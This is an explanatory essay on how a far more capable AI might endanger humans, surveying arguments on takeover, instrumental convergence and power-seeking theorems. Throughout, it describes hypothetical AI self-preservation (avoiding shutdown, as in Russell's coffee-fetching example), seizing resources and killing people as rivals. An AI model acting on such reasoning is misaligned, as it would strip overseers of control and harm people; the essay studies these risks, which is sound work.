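# How a far more capable AI could endanger humans through competition, resource use and side effects

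## How a stronger population can harm a weaker one without hostility

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that can do any mental work a person can do, and many researchers expect later systems to surpass people by a wide margin. Some of them think human extinction could follow. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever signed it, and according to MIRI's *The Problem* they are the three most cited living scientists in the field. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of such systems.)

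Few people who worry about extinction from AI expect it to hate anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, MIRI's president Nate Soares repeats a line from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else. A stronger population can ruin a weaker one while pursuing unrelated goals. This can happen in different ways, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

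The arguments concern a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and invention. MIRI's minimum picture is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or roughly two hundred years of thinking a week, though MIRI grants that experiments and construction would not speed up as much. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) starts from a weaker system, one at least as good as any human at approximately all tasks and substantially better at some. It adds that this system should be compared with humans who have AI tools of their own.

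No superintelligence exists as of October 2026. In May 2026, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the strongest model on its chart succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work.

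### The four routes

The first way a stronger population can harm a weaker one is by competing for the same resource. For example, a farmer who drills a deep borehole to get water may dry up the shallow well of the cottage next door without intending any harm.

In the second case, the stronger party uses the weaker one as an input. For example, a baker feeds yeast and keeps it warm so the dough rises, then kills it by baking the bread.

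Harm can also be a side effect of an unrelated project. When a council salts an icy road, the run-off can kill the hedge beside it, even though the council has no use for the hedge or its soil.

Lastly, the stronger party may remove the weaker one because it poses a threat. A householder who finds a wasps' nest above the front door may pay someone to destroy it, yet be content to have wasps at the far end of the garden.

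The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war distinguishes opportunistic killing, in which the killer uses the victims to gain something (bombing a city to break its government's will), from eliminative killing, in which the victims die because they pose a problem, as soldiers usually do. The yeast example is opportunistic and the wasp example is eliminative. Both differ from harm as a side effect, which is neither the aim of an action nor a means to that aim. The contrast between means and side effect is also central to the encyclopedia's entry *Doctrine of Double Effect*.

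By this standard the dry well is also a side effect, since the farmer gains nothing from the cottage's lack of water. Competition still deserves its own heading because the remedy is different. A change of method may remove a side effect with little sacrifice, but competition ends only when someone goes without. The council can keep the road passable and the hedge alive by spreading grit instead of salt, while the farmer can leave water for the cottage only by pumping less.

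MIRI sorts the dangers into three groups instead of four: resource extraction, competition for control and infrastructure proliferation. Its first group includes both the human body and air, sunlight, water and food, as matter and energy that an AI could use for other ends. The body is better treated separately, because an AI could kill people without using their bodies as material. Soares writes that consuming the Sun's output would be enough. MIRI's best-known comparison, of humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, also combines two routes to harm, because the builder wants the ground the grass grows in, and the machinery would flatten the grass even if the builder didn't.

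### What protects the weaker party

If the weaker population is useful, the stronger one has a reason to leave it some water in the well, to switch from road salt to grit, and perhaps to put up with a few wasps. But usefulness doesn't protect a population that is used as an input. Bakers put yeast in the oven, where it dies, because it is useful. Whether usefulness protects the weaker population therefore depends largely on whether the stronger one needs a living, willing partner or only the material.

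Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people underrate what a weak partner can offer. Ants could clean crevices, pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, which humans would plausibly pay for. Humans couldn't get this value by robbing the ants, because it exists only if the ants do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have no such need of people. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. Its example is chess, where a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. These claims only partly conflict, because Grace needs only that the weaker party be worth something, while Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would be the best option available. Whether the stronger party has reason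 to keep the weaker one depends on whether keeping it takes more resources than it yields, and whether a replacement could do the job with the same land and energy.

Being harmless protects a weaker population only from being removed as a threat, so it did not protect the hedge. It is also harder for humans to be harmless than it sounds. The threat Soares has in mind is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another with different goals, which could be a serious rival to the first. By that reasoning, humans would still count as dangerous if they scrapped every weapon but kept their chip factories and engineers.

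Distance protects a weaker population only until a stronger one wants the same resources. A cottage fifty miles from a farm's borehole is safe until the farm outgrows the local groundwater and lays a pipe. Soares gives two reasons why a superintelligence that could mine asteroids might still harm humans. First, it could freeze Earth from afar by enclosing the Sun in energy collectors. Second, an AI that gives humans no weight could take the resources of both Earth and the asteroids, as long as collecting each yields more than it uses. Distance also dilutes pollution, but any industry on Earth would share an atmosphere with humans.

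Some concern for the weaker party's survival would help on every route, but some routes require more of it than others. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks an extremely small motive to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial growth, because sparing them would require giving up very little. He does not think such a small motive would do much to protect people whose deaths would help an AI gain or keep power.

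### Misaligned, indifferent and hostile AI

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. This definition includes trivial cases, so Greenblatt uses "misaligned" only for systems that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. Grace, Young and Hart call a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win.

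An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether humans survive. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that when such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". An indifferent AI could also kill people deliberately, just as a householder can have a nest destroyed without malice. Removing people might be an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to achieve other goals. Acquiring energy and money and staying switched on are other examples.

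Much of the argument among specialists is about whether a real misaligned AI would give humans no weight at all. When readers objected that such an AI might still care a little, Soares answered that his post covered only the case of complete indifference, and that he thought instilling even slight care would be nearly as hard as instilling the full set of intended goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that there are many plausible ways for a mind to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

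A hostile AI has human death or harm among its aims. Greenblatt thinks one might arise because training data are full of humans, so a system might come out of training with preferences about humans in particular. Those preferences don't have to look like hatred. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as killing them. He considers such motives unlikely. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance that these motives cause extinction at about 4%, compared with about 15% for industrial growth.

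### Death, extinction and disempowerment

A takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not they die. A takeover therefore always disempowers people but need not kill them. Disempowerment may also happen without a seizure of power. AI Impacts describes a path on which AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they are better at getting them. Mass death can happen without disempowerment, for instance if an AI kills a great many people in a failed takeover. Extinction involves both mass death and disempowerment.

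A takeover by misaligned AIs would disempower humans by definition, but Greenblatt thinks it would probably not kill everyone. He estimates a 25% chance that such a takeover leads to literal extinction, meaning the death of every human within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51), although an outcome in which exactly half die is not especially likely. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

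MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction given that a takeover has already happened, while MIRI's figure also accounts for the possibility that no takeover occurs. MIRI's estimate of extinction given a takeover must therefore be higher still, so the disagreement is wider than the two numbers suggest.

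Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover than a stronger one would, because it would have more trouble securing victory by gentler means. Christiano likewise expects that weak systems might carry out lethal threats to make humans back down, or might be unable to protect themselves from humans without killing them.

Careless use of the terms has caused confusion. One reader of Soares's post, surprised that so many commenters doubted extinction, asked whether "P(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that a warning of certain death would mislead them if the speaker meant the loss of the galaxies. Soares agreed that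 the two must not be swapped. He wrote that he meant death, and that he thought humans were unlikely to live on confined to the solar system, though he found it plausible that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens.

### The main views

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Answering all three would still leave open why an AI that could win would harm people. There are six main views on that question, and several are compatible. Greenblatt, for example, holds versions of both the second and the fifth.

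- An indifferent AI takes everything it can use, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the likeliest outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources.
- Industry kills as a by-product: factories and power plants that build more of themselves without human labour wreck the human habitat, and Christiano finds this both more important and more plausible than the enclosure of the Sun.
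- Humans are priced out, because AI does all the work that once earned them a living (the essay *intelligence curse* warns that full automation would remove the need for ordinary people) and they can no longer pay for food, land and energy.
- Humans are attacked as rivals, since they oppose the AI's goals or could build a competitor to it.
- Humans are spared because it is cheap, at a cost that Greenblatt puts well below a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.
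- AI has no interests of its own that could conflict with ours, a view to which AI Impacts comes nearest with the objection that the goal-directedness worth paying for may not be the kind that zealously pursues one state of the world.

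## What human treatment of other species and of conquered peoples suggests

Nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence would treat a weaker population. But humans have often been the stronger party, and much of the fear of AI starts from how they have treated other animals and weaker groups of humans.

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The best-known version of the comparison is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. Russell observes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Samuel Butler's novel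 *Erewhon* (1872) contains an earlier version, in which opponents of machinery warn that people will become to machines what animals are to people. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture, where he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) breaks the comparison into the premises of a "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with something like the breadth of human ability.) Ngo argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, that those goals will by default differ from what people want, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was most confident that people will build AIs this intelligent and least confident that the AIs will be agents with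 large, long-term goals.

Neither author infers from the comparison alone that humans would die. The comparison is about disempowerment, and gorillas still exist. Predicting mass death requires a further claim about what the stronger party wants. Russell makes one separately, arguing that almost any objective gives a machine reason to acquire computing power and knowledge without limit. The disasters he imagines also harm people in different ways. In one, an AI told to cure cancer gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them, using people as a resource. In another, an AI reverses ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people suffocate as a side effect.

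Critics dispute an earlier step in the argument, that greater intelligence leads to dominance. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects three objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. The term "cognitive abilities" is vague, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. And human power may come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store what they learn and pass it on.

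Russell answers the point about vagueness by noting that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, yet their survival depends on human decisions. One species can evidently control another's fate without being better at every mental skill. The point about culture is harder to dismiss, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because AI systems learn from the written record of human culture, and developers can make as many copies of a trained system, with all its skills, as they have hardware to run. The elephant example does show that being somewhat cleverer than neighbouring species isn't enough to gain that kind of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses the second species argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic".

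### How humans have harmed other species

In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, ranked five direct causes of biodiversity loss. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation of wild plants and animals, climate change, pollution and invasive species. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022) ranked the causes again on a firmer statistical basis. The researchers screened about 45,000 studies and used the 163 that compared at least two of the causes. Changes in land and sea use again came first and exploitation second, but pollution moved up to third. Climate change and invasive species mattered significantly less than the top two.

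Land use harms other species mostly through competition. People clear a forest because they want the ground for crops, and the animals that lived there lose their habitat. Exploitation, which covers hunting, fishing and logging, uses the organisms themselves as resources. Pollution and climate change are side effects, and so are most biological invasions, as when rats leave a ship and eat the eggs of island birds.

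The ranking has no heading for animals that people kill as threats. Farmers killed wolves for taking sheep, but other species can do little to obstruct human plans and can't build anything that would. Humans might obstruct an AI's plans themselves and also build things that do. The animal record therefore probably understates how often a stronger party would kill people for obstructing it.

None of the five causes in the ranking involves a wish to exterminate anything. Whalers didn't want to run out of whales, and farmers who drain marshes are usually indifferent to the frogs that live there.

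Being useful to people did not save baker's yeast, but whether it protects animals has often depended on whether someone owns them. Cod and cattle are useful in much the same way, but nobody owns cod at sea, so each fleet has reason to catch them before another does. Cattle have owners who profit from keeping the herd going. There are now more than a billion cattle, while the aurochs, the wild ox from which they descend, died out in the seventeenth century. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, but being useful has not gotten them good treatment. They are about as disempowered as an animal can be, since farmers decide when a cow breeds, whether she keeps her calf and when she dies. Animals also lose this protection when people no longer need them, as horses did when engines took over their work.

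### When unequal human societies met

Colonial history is a closer comparison in one respect, because both sides could talk, bargain and make treaties. Whether that helped the weaker side depended a good deal on what the newcomers wanted.

In Australia, British settlers mainly wanted land. The Aboriginal communities they met were small and dispersed, and the settlers could earn more by grazing sheep on the land than by trading with its owners. So they took the land, and the owners lost their water and hunting grounds with it. When Aboriginal people resisted, or speared sheep to eat, settlers and police killed them as a danger to the farms. The killing grew out of competition for land, and settlers who arrived with no wish to harm anyone could end up taking part.

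The Portuguese who came to the coasts of Africa and India in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wanted goods that local people produced or traded. They built forts and used their ships' cannon to force monopolies on much larger states, but left most of the land in local hands. Trade didn't always protect independence for long. The East India Company arrived in India as a trading firm and eventually had its own army, collected taxes and made laws. But its revenue depended on the work of the people living there, so it had no reason to clear the land of its people, as settlers did in Australia to make pasture.

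The conquests of Mexico and Peru are limited evidence that a tiny group with better technology and planning can overthrow an empire, because the conquerors had other advantages too. Hernán Cortés had a small expeditionary force, but he fought alongside large numbers of people who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro had a few hundred men, and he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa when a civil war had divided the empire and disease had already weakened its population. The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, which gave them a reason to keep their new subjects alive. Epidemics still killed enormous numbers of these subjects, a side effect that the Spaniards didn't understand and couldn't stop.

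In all of these encounters the two sides were the same species and had the same mental abilities, but they differed in ships, weapons, organisation and immunity to disease. The cases show what people do with a large advantage in power, but they provide little evidence about what a large advantage in intelligence would bring. The stronger societies also included people whom the weaker side could eventually persuade. In 1992, two centuries after British colonisation began, Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine that the land had previously belonged to nobody. This was possible because Aboriginal Australians had survived and the courts would hear them.

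### How much depends on the comparison chosen

Animals and colonies are only two of the possible comparisons, and someone who expects AI to go well can choose others. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered a large number of them to see what range of forecasts they produce. Each is a reference class, a set of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might be grouped with. A forecaster takes the frequency of disaster in the class as a starting probability, then adjusts it for whatever is special about the new case. Freitas-Groff looked at human extinction and at the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. His weighted averages for the first fifty years, with the range of estimates in brackets, are as follows.

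| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | 13.7% |
| Consumer products | 2.3% (near 0 to 58.5%) | – |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |

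Some entries are proxies, such as the share of consumer products with a serious defect and the 13.7% chance that a major invention transforms society. Even so, starting from the arrival of a new species gives an average chance of extinction more than a thousand times higher than starting from asteroids and similar threats.

The estimate depends almost as much on which species are counted within a class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant newcomer, the extinction rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also wanted to count other intelligent species, most of which have caused no such extinctions. He knows of no extinctions caused by the seven other great ape species, so the average across all eight is 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. Across roughly 450 primate species, it falls to 50% ÷ 450 ≈ 0.11%. He also includes invasive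 mammals because they bring new abilities into an ecosystem, even if they aren't intelligent. Each predator that people introduce raises an island bird's chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters don't raise it.

Whether to divide by eight, by 450 or not at all depends on what made humans so destructive. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This may show that superior intelligence usually does little harm, which is a reason to divide. Or there may be a threshold of planning and invention that only humans have crossed, in which case the other apes are no evidence of what happens beyond it. The second reading seems to fit a superintelligence better, since it would be well past any such threshold. That favors the undivided figures, but they also differ. The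 50% applies to megafauna, which suffered unusually badly. For mammals of all sizes, Freitas-Groff projects from their current conservation status that about 16% of species will die out within a century.

Combining all his classes, he estimates the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. An ordinary weighted average gives about 4%, while a geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, gives about 0.03%. He puts the chance that AI will control the resources humans now have at 5% to 60%. He considers the most distinctive finding to be that, on this evidence, humans are much more likely to lose resources to AI than to be wiped out by it. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, and he chose the weights using his own judgement.

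The animal record doesn't show that gap. In the species class, the average chance of extinction (6.7%) is slightly higher than the average share of resources taken (6.0%). The gap comes from classes such as governments, inventions and the growth of automation, in which people mostly continue to live alongside things more powerful than themselves. Anyone who uses Freitas-Groff's result to argue that AI would take a large share of resources but leave people alive therefore has to explain why the comparison with governments and machines fits better than the one with other species.

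Sceptics call this exercise reference-class tennis, because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which ones a given forecast depends on. High estimates of the danger rely on comparisons with what humans did to animals. The highest figure in his collection is the 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) that disappeared, well below MIRI's figure of over 90%. An estimate that high therefore needs reasons to think that AI would be worse for humans than humans were for megafauna.

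### What carries over to AI

Freitas-Groff admits that disease, hunting and over-harvesting may have no counterpart in AI, but he includes them because he sees them all as cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species". That seems to stretch the analogy too far. Much of the death toll among large animals, and in Mexico and Peru, came from hunting or disease. An AI doesn't eat meat or carry smallpox, so it would have to reproduce these causes deliberately, if at all. Habitat loss and pollution seem more likely to carry over, because they require only that the stronger party wants land or energy, or does damage in getting it, and gives little weight to the weaker party's losses. Alliances may carry over too, since an AI that needed help could look for human partners among people with grievances, as Cortés did.

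The largest difference is where the stronger party's motives come from. Ngo worries that his own argument relies too much on anthropomorphism, and he notes that human success required both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", which evolution supplied. AI developers choose the training data, test the result and can retrain it or decline to release it. No weaker species or conquered people had a similar chance to shape the stronger party's motives. Freitas-Groff accepts this as a reason his species figures may be too high, but on balance he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI might become much further ahead of humans than humans are of other animals.

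Russell doubts that the lack of an evolved drive would make much difference. A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If he is right, self-preservation requires only a definite objective, not an instinct. But his argument applies only to systems that pursue objectives in this way, and Ngo was least confident in the premise that AI systems would.

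Even if about 16% of mammal species die out in the next century, most will survive. People also pay to protect animals that bring them little profit. Rangers guard the mountain gorillas of central Africa, for example, and their numbers have grown since the 1980s. But many species have survived simply because humans haven't yet wanted the places where they live. A species also counts as surviving when only a few hundred of its members are left, so humanity could survive in that sense even if nearly all of its eight billion people died. Still, conservation shows that a dominant species with even a modest concern for others can leave many of them alive, and that the gap in power doesn't by itself determine how the weaker side fares.

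In an interview for The Times, Danny Fortson asked Russell how anyone could expect a vastly superior AI to go on working for people, given that humans were the gorillas in this story. Russell, in Fortson's paraphrase, thought it a leap to assume that machines would treat humans as humans have treated lesser species. The gorilla comparison gives good reason to expect that human survival would depend on what a superintelligence did, but it doesn't show what such a system would want. The case for extinction has to come from arguments about the system's goals and what those goals would lead it to do with the Earth.

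## The view that an indifferent AI would take everything it can use

The best-known argument about what a superintelligence would do with the Earth requires almost no knowledge of its goals. Whatever they were, it could achieve more of them with more matter and energy, including some that people need to live.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, put the idea forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise him as arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gain computing power and amass resources. Doing so might have harmful side effects even if the systems' final goals were harmless.

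The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own mind, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers have to do wherever they are going.

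The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such an AI would start with steel wire, but it could make more paperclips with more mines, factories and power stations, and eventually it would want the land under people's houses. The paperclips stand for any goal that takes no account of people. On this view, purely intellectual goals are no safer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

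### The argument step by step

In its modern form, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the argument has five premises.

1. The AI has goals, and it chooses actions by how well they serve those goals.
2. For most goals, an AI can do better with more matter and energy, however much it already has.
3. Humans are made of matter, and they live on land, water, food and sunlight that an AI could put to other uses.
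4. An indifferent AI gives no weight to human survival, so it has no reason to leave people their share if taking it yields more than it costs.
5. The AI is powerful enough to take that share.

It follows that the AI takes the share and people die. Premise 3 could be true even if human bodies were worthless as material, since losing the sunlight would be enough to kill people. Premise 5 concerns who would win a conflict, which is a separate question. Premise 4 is mostly a definition, but it leaves open whether any real AI would be indifferent in this sense. The dispute is mainly about that question and premises 1 and 2.

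The words "however much it already has" in premise 2 make the argument threatening. An AI that needed only one power station could get it without hurting anyone.

### Why the AI would not stop at enough

Yudkowsky defends those words in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

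He argues that an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to accept even a small loss of sunlight to spare Earth. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Being able to afford the gift doesn't give him a reason to make it. The small size of the loss would matter a great deal if the AI cared even slightly about people, but not if it didn't care at all.

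An AI may keep using resources even if its goal has an upper limit. Suppose an AI wants there to be a million paperclips and has made them. As Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014), it still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9999% sure, and could become 99.99999% sure by covering a country with cameras and spare factories, its chance of success rises by nine in ten million. An AI that cares about nothing else will take that improvement, though even a tiny dislike of using resources would stop it. Some philosophers would also question whether so small a change counts as serving the goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

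A lazy AI, one that accepts any plan that is good enough, might not take everything it can use. Yudkowsky replies that building a tireless servant might itself be good enough, and might even take the least effort, in which case the servant would be dangerous even though the lazy AI was harmless. This shows that a lazy AI could cause expansion, but not that it would. Many plans would be good enough, and most presumably don't involve building a more ambitious AI. The danger grows with the number of lazy systems, though, because if thousands ran for years, only one would have to choose to build such a successor.

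Yudkowsky's third argument is that developers want more than an unambitious AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks training on hard problems teaches a system to persist and look for ways round obstacles. If one company settled for an easygoing system, a competitor would keep developing more driven ones. He sees the same pattern in history, where many people were content in peasant huts but the species spread across the land and built rockets. A friend's lack of ambition doesn't reassure him much either, because the friend has never been offered the universe.

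Commercial pressure probably weeds out systems that do too little, but it also works against systems that seize resources. A customer who wants an AI to run a warehouse would complain if it took over neighbouring buildings. Companies therefore have reason to select for systems that persist at a task within limits, at least where they can see a system break those limits. Yudkowsky's example of the AI in the woods explains why developers won't stop at a system that does nothing useful, but a system can be useful without trying to take everything it can use.

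### What the theorems prove

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The model has a finite set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

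In a simple example, an agent can go left to end state A, or right to a junction where it can choose end state B, C or D. It stays for ever in the end state it reaches, and it is so patient that only the end state matters. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With *n* end states beyond the junction, the probability that going right is optimal is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 99.9% for a thousand.

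If A stands for shutdown, most agents in this example will avoid it, even without fearing death, because what they want is probably somewhere other than A.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the largest total reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has power 1/2 in A, the average of one draw, and 3/4 at the junction, the average of the best of three draws.

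The theorems also apply when rewards are not drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on A in six of them and beyond the junction in the other 18, so most assignments favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for many larger environments in which the long-run possibilities on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other. In one of their examples, the video game Pac-Man, a patient player does better by avoiding the ghosts for most reward functions, including many unlike the game's own score, because death ends all other possibilities.

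The proofs by Turner and colleagues fall well short of showing that an AI would strip the Earth. They cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, while trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Even in the worlds the proofs cover, more power isn't always the better choice. In one example, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3. The state with less power is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn rewards, because the other route is usually a detour.

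### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gets a less alarming result from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it will tend towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged or give it more choices later. He finds no tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other.

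Gallow also objects to the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about Sia's desires.

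A better reply is that energy is useful for what it makes possible later. Sia may not care about owning a power station, but over a long series of decisions it would help her bring about whatever she does care about. Gallow's finding about later choices partly supports this reply, but he denies that what he found amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. He also points out that more options aren't always useful, since they take longer to weigh up and can cause resentment and competition.

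Tarsney's analysis helps show when each side is right. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about from it, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it improves on the other in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power might come close to improving a position in every direction, because they help with almost anything.

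But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then which position gives an agent more power can depend on its goals. One of Tarsney's proofs uses a simple case with four outcomes. A "veto" position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster scores 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that values only one outcome scores 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost.

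An agent with near-absolute power, however, could bring about almost any outcome, so it would almost surely be at least nearly as well off as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Tarsney concludes that most agents would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little about AIs that live among many rivals of similar strength. The take-everything view is about a superintelligence with a good chance of gaining control, which is the case where the mathematics most supports the view.

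An agent can have control without ruining things for everyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses anything. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### From some power to all of it

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the argument's defenders have established a weaker claim than the one they need. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first may be true, but catastrophe requires the third, which is much stronger. He says money would help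 him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

In both examples the powerful party cares about those who would lose, so the examples don't refute the argument about an indifferent AI. They do show how much that argument depends on the assumption of indifference. An AI can be misaligned without being indifferent. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He thinks catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that cares about something else so much that the rest hardly counts. The second possibility means that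 a little concern for people may not be enough to protect them, because an AI could give them some weight and still take their share if it valued the extra resources more.

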